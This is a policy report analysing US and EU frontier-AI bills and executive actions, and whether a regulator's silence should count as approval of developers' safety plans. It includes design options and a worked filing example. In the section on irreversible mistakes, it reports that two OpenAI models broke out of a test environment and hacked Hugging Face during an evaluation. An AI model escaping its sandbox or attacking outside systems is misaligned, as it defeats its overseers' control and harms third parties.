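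The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it was introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors and takes its main provisions from a 269-page discussion draft. It would require a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it does. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

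The plan would not need an official's approval. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for plans, and existing large developers would have to publish theirs within a year. If the under secretary missed the deadline, the developers would still have to publish plans covering the subjects listed in the bill, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but the requirements would be less detailed.

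To develop, release or run a frontier model, a large developer would also have to register by filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a fee. It would not have to wait for the under secretary to accept the statement.

Under the bill, as under California's law, large developers would submit a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The bill does require the under secretary's agreement on one small point, a switch to another schedule, so an unanswered request to switch would leave the three-month schedule in force.

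### Verifiers without licences

The under secretary's silence matters much more in licensing the companies that check developers. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization. This organization would judge whether a developer's plan and practices are good enough, whereas the annual auditor checks whether the developer follows its own plan. The organization would report at least every six months.

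A verifier needs a licence from the under secretary, who must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for deciding an application. An applicant that gets no answer cannot start work, so silence affects it much as a refusal would.

The same silence, however, in effect exempts the largest developers from their duty to hire a verifier. That duty begins no earlier than one year after the under secretary licenses the first organization with the capacity to do the work. If the under secretary takes two years to issue that licence, the duty cannot begin for three years. If the under secretary never issues one, the duty never begins.

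This is practical, since the law cannot sensibly punish a developer for failing to hire an organization that does not exist. But the developers would gain from the delay, and under the bill neither they nor the under secretary would lose anything if the delay continued. Congress could change this by requiring the government to do the assessments itself until it licenses a verifier.

Even when a verifier is in place, its criticism does not stop a release. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The developer then reports to the under secretary, who does not have to respond. If the opinion is negative, the developer can keep offering the model unless some other provision applies. The verifier has to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce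 only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and must then do so within 72 hours.

### Stop orders that run out

The Secretary of Commerce could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order requires a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model restricted after that, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding.

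Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, which expires by 15 April. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on that day, the secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary cannot issue a final order before making this decision, and must issue it while the provisional order is still in force, which leaves about five days if the decision comes on 10 April.

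If the hearing runs a week late, the provisional order expires. The secretary can then no longer issue a final order, and can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. The developer may resume whatever the secretary had stopped, even though the secretary has already judged the danger to be imminent. This part of the FRONTIER Act is closer to deemed approval than anything in its rules on safety plans, because the secretary's failure to act in time restores permission.

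The time limits protect a developer from an official who stops its model on a suspicion and never justifies the decision. This matters because courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. But 45 days is a short time to investigate an unfamiliar danger, and the developer may hold most of the evidence. A rule that extended the order while the developer was late in handing over documents would give it less reason to delay.

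Silence has the opposite effect when a developer asks the secretary to lift an order early. The secretary must answer within 14 days, but if no answer comes, the order stays in force until its original expiry date. The secretary therefore cannot use silence to keep a model restricted for long.

The bill makes the Commerce Department's orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department let an order expire, no other part of the federal government could restrict the model for that reason. The bill also stops states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. Its description of outside assessment mentions requirements to obtain "approval" as a condition of release, so a state probably could not adopt either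 express or deemed approval for safety plans.

Under this bill, the under secretary's minimum requirements for safety plans would be agency rules, and the SANDBOX Act would let companies ask for exemptions from such rules. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could ask to be excused from some of the requirements, and if the Commerce Department did not respond, the White House would have to presume that the department did not object.

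### Access before release

Other proposals would let government experts test a model before release without giving them the power to approve it. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in early June 2026, invites developers to submit certain models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) stresses that taking part is voluntary. A developer that hears nothing can therefore release its model on the planned date.

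The lack of a legal effect does not mean that developers can safely ignore the process. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration had reacted haphazardly to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and that its standards were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators belong to the opposing party, but their complaint points to a real difficulty. A developer that doesn't know what the government is looking for cannot tell whether silence means that the testers found nothing or that an objection is coming.

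In July, Warner had introduced a mandatory version, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It would also have to add the model to a federal registry. The NSA would share guidance on security threats, but the company would not have to follow it.

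As King & Spalding notes, the bill does not require tests to be finished before release, and it has no provision for tests that are unfinished after 21 days. The 21 days are a waiting period, and the NSA's answer does not affect when it ends. A company that gave the NSA access on 1 March could release its model on 22 March even if nobody at the agency had opened the files.

However, the bill's penalty clause fines companies that fail to give access in time at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". The bill sets no date by which the NSA must provide that guidance. If a company gave access only ten days before release and the NSA sent its guidance 60 days after release, the minimum fine would be $6 million. Each further day without guidance would add $100,000 to the minimum.

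The company would first have seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. Withdrawal might be impossible if the company had released the weights for download. The clause may be a drafting mistake, since the sponsors could have based the fine on the number of days without access. Under the current wording, what happens to a company that breaks the access rule depends on how quickly the NSA answers.

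Cruz blocked passage of Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, in September. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey as the other sponsors. The bill would reportedly extend the period before release to 45 days, giving testers more than twice as long as the July bill. A longer period alone does not settle what a developer may do on day 46 if the testers have not finished.

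A stricter bill from 2025 avoids that question. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a proposal by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to keep advanced models off the market until they meet federal safety criteria. The text on congress.wiki bars anyone from releasing an advanced system without complying with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. Because the ban depends on compliance, a developer could not escape it just by waiting.

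### The texts compared

The table shows what each text would mean for a company that files its documents, or gives access to its model, and hears nothing.

| Law or bill | What the company provides, and to whom | Time limit | Effect of the government's silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | A testing plan, to a national authority | 30 days | The test may start, unless national law has no tacit approval |
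| EU AI Act, Article 60a | A testing plan, to a national authority | None | The test cannot start |
| Romney's bill (lapsed) | Test results and a notice, to the Commerce Department | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | No ban on release |
| SANDBOX Act | A request for an exemption, to the White House, which forwards it to agencies | 90 days, or 120 if extended | The agency is presumed not to object, but a written agreement must follow |
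| California, New York and Illinois laws | A safety plan, to the public | None for approval | None |
| FRONTIER Act, safety plans | A safety plan, to the public | None for approval | None |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional stop orders | A request for a hearing, to the Secretary of Commerce | 30 days for the decision, 45 at most for the order | The order expires |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access to a model, to the government | Up to 30 days before release | None |
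| Secure AI Development Act | Access to a model, to the NSA | At least 21 days before release | The release may go ahead |

None of these texts treats a frontier developer's safety plan as approved because a regulator missed a deadline. Romney's bill comes closest, but it concerns test results for a particular model. The texts that mention safety plans do not provide for approval, and those that give a regulator's silence legal effect do so only for a test, an exemption or a stop order.

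### Where the bills stand

All the pending federal bills were stalled in early October 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. The Senate has left too, and Warner expects Congress to be away until after 3 November, according to Belmore. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as Romney's did, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

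As of August, AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no progress on the Secure AI Development Act since its introduction. King & Spalding thought Warner's July bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

Two unfinished proposals could still change what happens when the government does not answer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, a draft by Senate negotiators that would also override state AI laws. If the final text only let the government block models, a developer could release its model unless officials blocked it in time. If the text required clearance before release, the developer would have to wait for an answer.

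On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan calling for independent audits of the most dangerous models before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that she could chair the committee again if her party wins the Senate in November. The plan is an outline, so it leaves open whether a developer could release a model before the auditor had finished.

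## Arguments over silent approval of AI safety plans

No law yet treats a frontier developer's safety plan as approved because a regulator failed to answer, so people have mostly argued about silent approval in two related disputes. The first is over the SANDBOX Act, Senator Cruz's bill to let AI companies seek exemptions from federal rules. Under the bill, the White House would presume that an agency has no objection if it misses a 90-day deadline. The second is over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company at first released to only a few partners in June 2026 at the government's request.

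### What supporters want from a deadline

Cruz's main argument is that delay is harmful. In *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the Senate Commerce Committee statement that introduced the bill, he warned that China could win the race to develop AI, and the committee complained that outdated or inflexible rules were holding American developers back. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, made a similar point about safety testing. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, he and other advisers warned that overzealous testing, whoever carried it out, could slow the release of new models.

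The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* gives the more concrete example of a device that reads heart images. The device could improve each time it receives data from more patients, but its maker may need FDA approval for even a minor adjustment. If the maker could improve the device every month and each review took three months, patients would always be using a version three months out of date.

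This is a good argument for letting small changes through quickly. It is weaker for a safety plan for a much more capable model, because the change is large and reviewers have little experience with anything like it. The argument about China applies to every kind of delay, so a legislature that accepts it could also set a short deadline and hire enough people to meet it. Whether a plan should be approved when the regulator doesn't respond still depends on how likely an unread plan is to be adequate and how much harm a bad one could do.

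Supporters also want to put pressure on agencies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of statements in favour of the bill, quotes the Abundance Institute as saying that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators". None of the statements mentions the 90-day presumption, but this one comes closest to defending it. An agency loses little by delaying an application for a year, while the applicant may lose a year's sales. If silence counts as approval, an agency that wants to refuse an application has to act before the deadline.

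Anna Aurilio of the Economic Security Project, which opposes the bill, describes the same feature as its main fault. According to *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025), an article in The American Prospect by Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, she objects that existing rules normally stay in force unless someone makes the case for lifting them, whereas the bill requires people who want to keep the rules to act. So the two sides largely agree about what the default does but disagree about who should have to act.

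Aurilio seems to be right about safety plans, at least for severe risks, because the developer has most of the evidence. The Abundance Institute's concern about idle agencies is still fair. A legislature could address it by penalizing the agency without putting the public at risk, but the penalty would have to be severe enough to make the agency act on time. The EPA refunds a company's fee when the agency is late in reviewing a new chemical, but this has not kept its reviews on time.

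The chip designer Arm supports the bill because it would make regulation more predictable. A company that knows it will have an answer within 90 or 120 days can book computing capacity and plan its launch. The law firm Steptoe adds that the government could expressly revoke an exemption only if the company broke its terms, which gives companies some assurance that applying is worth the effort.

That kind of certainty would be dangerous for safety plans. A regulator that later found a serious flaw could do nothing about it as long as the developer was following the plan. Companies also do not always want approval without review. Those selling shares to the public usually give up their right to have their filings take effect automatically, so that the SEC's staff can read them first. A frontier developer might similarly prefer a deadline for the regulator to make a decision over a deadline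 after which silence counts as approval.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The dispute over GPT-5.6 gives supporters of deadlines a better example than anything in the statements for the SANDBOX Act. The White House set up voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and said the order did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said this was so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone.

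On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it limited access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, argues that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

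The delay lasted about twelve days, which is short compared with drug or chemical reviews. But OpenAI could not have known on 26 June how short it would be, because the government had not published a standard for the model to meet or a deadline for its decision. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it declined to make the text public.

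Two groups that agree about little else have criticized informal approval. Londoño dislikes approval systems like the FDA's but thinks the informal version is worse, since a formal regulator must at least publish its reasons and allow an appeal. He notes that nobody outside the process knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It fears that an administration could use an unwritten veto to help its friends. For example, officials could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", and deny it to the other party's. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any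 restriction, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule one. Londoño also wants a statutory regime. Neither proposes treating silence as approval.

Deemed approval would still help with one part of the problem, the unwritten veto, in which officials hold up a release without signing anything. If their silence counted as approval after a fixed date, an official who wanted more delay would have to object in writing, and a court could read the objection.

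But deemed approval would not have helped OpenAI much. Under a 60-day rule, the company might have waited longer than twelve days, and it was already free to release the model on 26 June if it was willing to anger the government. A company afraid to use that freedom may be just as afraid to use a deemed approval, especially if officials can still impose export controls the next day. The statute would also have to bar officials from using other powers to stop a release on grounds the review covered, as the FRONTIER Act does for imminent catastrophic risks.

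A silent-approval rule would also have to set its deadline for the people who actually make the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the government's testing centre was only peripherally involved in the decisions about Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. For Anthropic's models, people close to the president seem to have had much more influence, and a 60-day limit on the centre would not have bound them.

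The episode is therefore a stronger argument for published standards, written reasons and a deadline than for approval by silence. Deemed refusal would also have given OpenAI a decision to appeal.

### Who would read the plans

Critics of the SANDBOX Act doubt that agencies have the staff to meet its 90-day deadline. Gyauch-Lewis thought that the deadline would be daunting even in good times, and that years of declining capacity and recent cuts had made serious scrutiny unlikely. A regulator of safety plans might well have more trouble meeting a deadline, because it would need specialists who can earn far more at the companies they review.

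The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it did in each of the previous two years. A House bill would raise this to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million a year. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year loan.

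Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center and almost six times the funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story from November on ABC News, says the American budget is about an eighth of the British one. The two funding ratios differ mainly because of the loan, and both imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

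CAISI's problems go beyond money. In April the White House removed its new director within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned a few months later. The administration has since renamed the centre, which still had no permanent head in November. In June officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. It also has no power to approve or refuse anything, so Congress would have to give it that power as well as more staff.

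The EU has more people, though few work on frontier models. The EU AI Office employs about 145 people in all, a Commission official told the Swedish outlet Dagens PS (*EU blir världens AI-polis*). The unit that supervises the most capable models had 36 when it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Dagens PS reports that the work will probably need more than 150.

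AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was gaining another 38 people to monitor AI companies. The existing unit is about that size, so the reports may be describing the same team. If they are not, the number of people doing this work has roughly doubled.

One reply to the worry about staffing is that only a few companies build the most dangerous models. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that regulators should concentrate on those companies. Suppose 36 people each work 220 days a year and spend half that time on safety plans. If ten developers each file four plans a year, the team has 99 working days per plan, which should be enough for a careful review. If every update needs its own document and the developers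 file 400 a year in total, the team has about ten days for each.

The staff would also have other work. On 29 August the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, sent to developers that reportedly included some of the most advanced. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Staff have to read the answers, and if the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

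A supporter of deemed approval could also cite thin staffing, since an understaffed agency that must explicitly approve each plan will delay good plans along with bad ones. That is true, but a staff shortage makes every default worse and is not in itself a reason to prefer one, so critics also need an argument about the harm from a bad plan.

### Floods of filings

Gyauch-Lewis also worries that companies could send agencies more applications than the agencies can read. The SANDBOX Act does not appear to limit how many applications a company may file or how many rules one application may cover. Lawyers could file thousands, and the White House would presume that the agency had no objection to those it had not reviewed. Once an exemption took effect, the government would publish it with a shorter form that other companies could use to request the same exemption, so one exemption could lead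 to many more applications.

The applications could also come from many industries. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen points out that the bill's definitions could cover almost anything with a computer in it. Public Citizen, which lost the case about silent approval of New England's electricity prices, complained that the bill would "automatically grant waivers" after 90 days of inaction, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. This slightly overstates the bill's effect, because the company would still need a signed agreement, but an agency that had not read the application would be badly placed to negotiate one.

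There are far fewer frontier developers than companies that sell products containing a computer, so this objection carries less weight for safety plans. A legislature could also charge a fee for each filing or limit each developer to one open filing at a time. These measures would discourage deliberate flooding but would help less with a real increase in the number of new models, each of which might deserve a review.

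### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Public Citizen also objects that the SANDBOX Act would let technology companies experiment on the public. When Cruz announced the bill, he said that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that conduct that is illegal without AI would still be illegal with it. He is partly right, since Steptoe notes that consumers could still sue a company with an exemption and that states could probably still enforce their own laws. But the federal government could not enforce the waived rule while the company kept to the agreement.

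Lawsuits work reasonably well when a lending app overcharges its customers, but they are a poor remedy for catastrophic risks. An accident that killed thousands could bankrupt the company responsible, and survivors would then recover only part of their losses. EU regulators' power to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is more useful, but such an order would not remove copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

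A supporter might answer that keeping a model off the market does not make it safe. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This happened during an evaluation, so a rule about when a model may go on sale would not have prevented it.

The answer is a good objection to any scheme that covers only releases. A safety plan should also cover how the developer tests its models and uses them internally. If a regulator's silence approved the whole plan, it would also approve the part about test environments. The Hugging Face incident is therefore a reason for someone to read that part before the developer starts its most dangerous tests.

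### Plans that change during the review

Safety plans may change faster than anyone can review them, and both sides can cite this in their arguments. Suppose a developer files a plan on 1 March under a 60-day rule and revises it on 15 April. If the revision restarts the review period, the regulator has until 14 June, but a developer that revises its plan every six weeks will never get approval by silence. If the revision does not restart the period, it ends on 30 April, when the regulator has had the new text for only 15 days.

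Supporters can fairly say that the first version of the rule would punish developers for improving their plans. The second would reward a developer for submitting its most doubtful change late. Treating large and small revisions differently would reduce both problems, but someone would have to decide which revisions are small.

Any approval of a safety plan, express or silent, should apply to a dated version, because the developer may later change the plan. If an official signs a plan on 30 April and the developer changes it on 10 May, the signature covers a document that the developer no longer follows.

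### Silence as a defence

After an accident, a developer could tell a court that the regulator had the developer's plan for 60 days and raised no objection. A jury might take this as evidence that the plan was reasonable, even if nobody at the regulator had opened it. Customers and insurers could make the same mistake earlier, when deciding whether to rely on the model.

A statute can largely prevent people from mistaking a regulator's silence for a finding about safety by stating that it is not one and prohibiting anyone from presenting it as one. American securities law already has similar rules for share offerings.

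Such a clause does less to change what people believe. Someone who hears that a plan "cleared" a federal review will probably assume that a reviewer read it, and can only find out otherwise if the agency publishes what it did. CAISI's reports on models might once have helped, but it stopped publishing them in June.

### Six ways to design the rule

Drafters could combine several of the following devices instead of approving every unread plan or blocking every one. Most of these devices come from other fields. Where no author or bill is named, applying them to AI safety plans is this report's own analysis.

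The first is a completeness check before the review period starts. The agency might have ten days to confirm that the plan covers every required subject and includes the test results it relies on. If the agency missed that deadline, the filing would count as complete. This is a limited form of deemed approval, but it only starts the longer review.

Pausing the review clock gives the agency the full time it was promised. The clock could pause once while the developer answers the agency's questions, and automatically whenever the agency has no funding. The SANDBOX Act provides for a single 30-day extension, which is simpler, but Gyauch-Lewis points out that the White House would not have to grant it. A fixed extension is also too short for a long government shutdown and longer than necessary for a simple question.

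Deemed approval could apply only to minor revisions, which would address the Reason Foundation's complaint about small adjustments to medical devices. A list of these revisions in the statute would work better than a general word like "minor". The list might include a new contact person or a second outside assessor, and exclude any change to a risk threshold, a safeguard or the capabilities of the models that the plan covers. If a developer mislabeled a large change as a listed revision, the agency's silence should not count as approval.

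Above some level of risk, silence could count as refusal. Londoño wants any statutory regime to apply only to significant risks and prefers criteria tied to specific dangers over a general measure such as computing power. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as how much it helps a novice make a biological weapon, would suit his view better than one of 10^26 operations. But it would be harder to apply, since the agency would need the developer's test results to know whether silence meant approval or refusal. The developer could have a right to written reasons within, say, two weeks of a silent refusal.

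A missed deadline could also send the file to a named official, who would have to sign a decision. The SANDBOX Act has a one-sided version of this, because a company can appeal an agency's refusal to the White House, but its customers have no similar route when an agency stays silent. A fairer rule would send every overdue file to the head of the agency, whether approval or refusal was likely. The statute would also need to name a deputy, because CAISI has gone so long without a permanent director. The official might still sign without reading the file, but the public would know who was responsible for the decision.

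Silence could produce a provisional acceptance, which the agency could revoke without new evidence. It would give the developer no defence in court. This resembles the Dutch rule under which an authority could withdraw a permit granted by silence within six weeks. Provisional acceptance works if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Developers would object that customers will not build products on a model that could disappear, so the period for revoking acceptance without new evidence should probably be short.

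### One filing under three rules

Suppose a regulator has accepted a developer's safety plan, and the developer then trains a more capable model. On 28 September the developer files a revised plan with new safeguards for biological and cyber risks. The regulator has 60 days to review it, but the government shuts down on 1 October and the regulator's staff don't return until 12 November.

The first rule combines deemed approval with a ten-day completeness check and a clock that stops during a shutdown. Two days of the check have passed by the end of September, so the staff finish it on 19 November. The 60 days then end on 18 January, and if nobody answers, the developer may release the model the next day. Without the shutdown, the period would have ended on 7 December. The regulator keeps its full review time, but a political dispute delays the developer by six weeks. A plan for a more dangerous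 model can still be approved without anyone reading it, for instance if 30 other filings were waiting when the staff returned.

The second rule is deemed refusal, with overdue files going to the head of the agency. The clock can safely keep running during the shutdown because silence does not approve any plan. The 60 days end on 27 November, and the head of the agency then has 14 days, until 11 December, to sign a decision. A developer with a good plan could therefore get an answer more than five weeks before it could rely on silence under the first rule. If the head of the agency also fails to answer, the developer has to keep waiting and can ask a court to order a decision. An official with many overdue files might refuse this one to be safe, so the duty to give reasons matters.

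Under the third rule, the clock keeps running and silence leads to provisional acceptance. The developer can release the model on 28 November, although the regulator's office has been open for only 18 of the 60 days. For the next 90 days, until 25 February, the regulator can revoke the acceptance simply because it finds the plan inadequate.

| Rule | Days the office is open before silence takes effect | Earliest release if nobody ever answers |
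|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval, with a completeness check and a clock that stops | 70, including the 10-day check | 19 January |
| Deemed refusal, with overdue files going to the head of the agency | 18, then 14 more for the head of the agency | None without a court's help |
| Provisional acceptance | 18 | 28 November |

The second rule seems the best of the three for this filing. The model is more capable than the last one, so the earlier acceptance is little evidence that the new safeguards are enough, and the shutdown makes it especially likely that nobody has read a plan that goes unanswered. The third rule would be reasonable if the developer had only replaced one outside assessor with another.

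The third rule also depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Suppose the developer releases it on 28 November, and on 10 December a reviewer opens the file and finds that the developer skipped a required test for biological risks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the regulator can have it switched off that day, after 12 days of use. If the developer published the weights, the regulator can revoke the acceptance but cannot take back the copies already downloaded.
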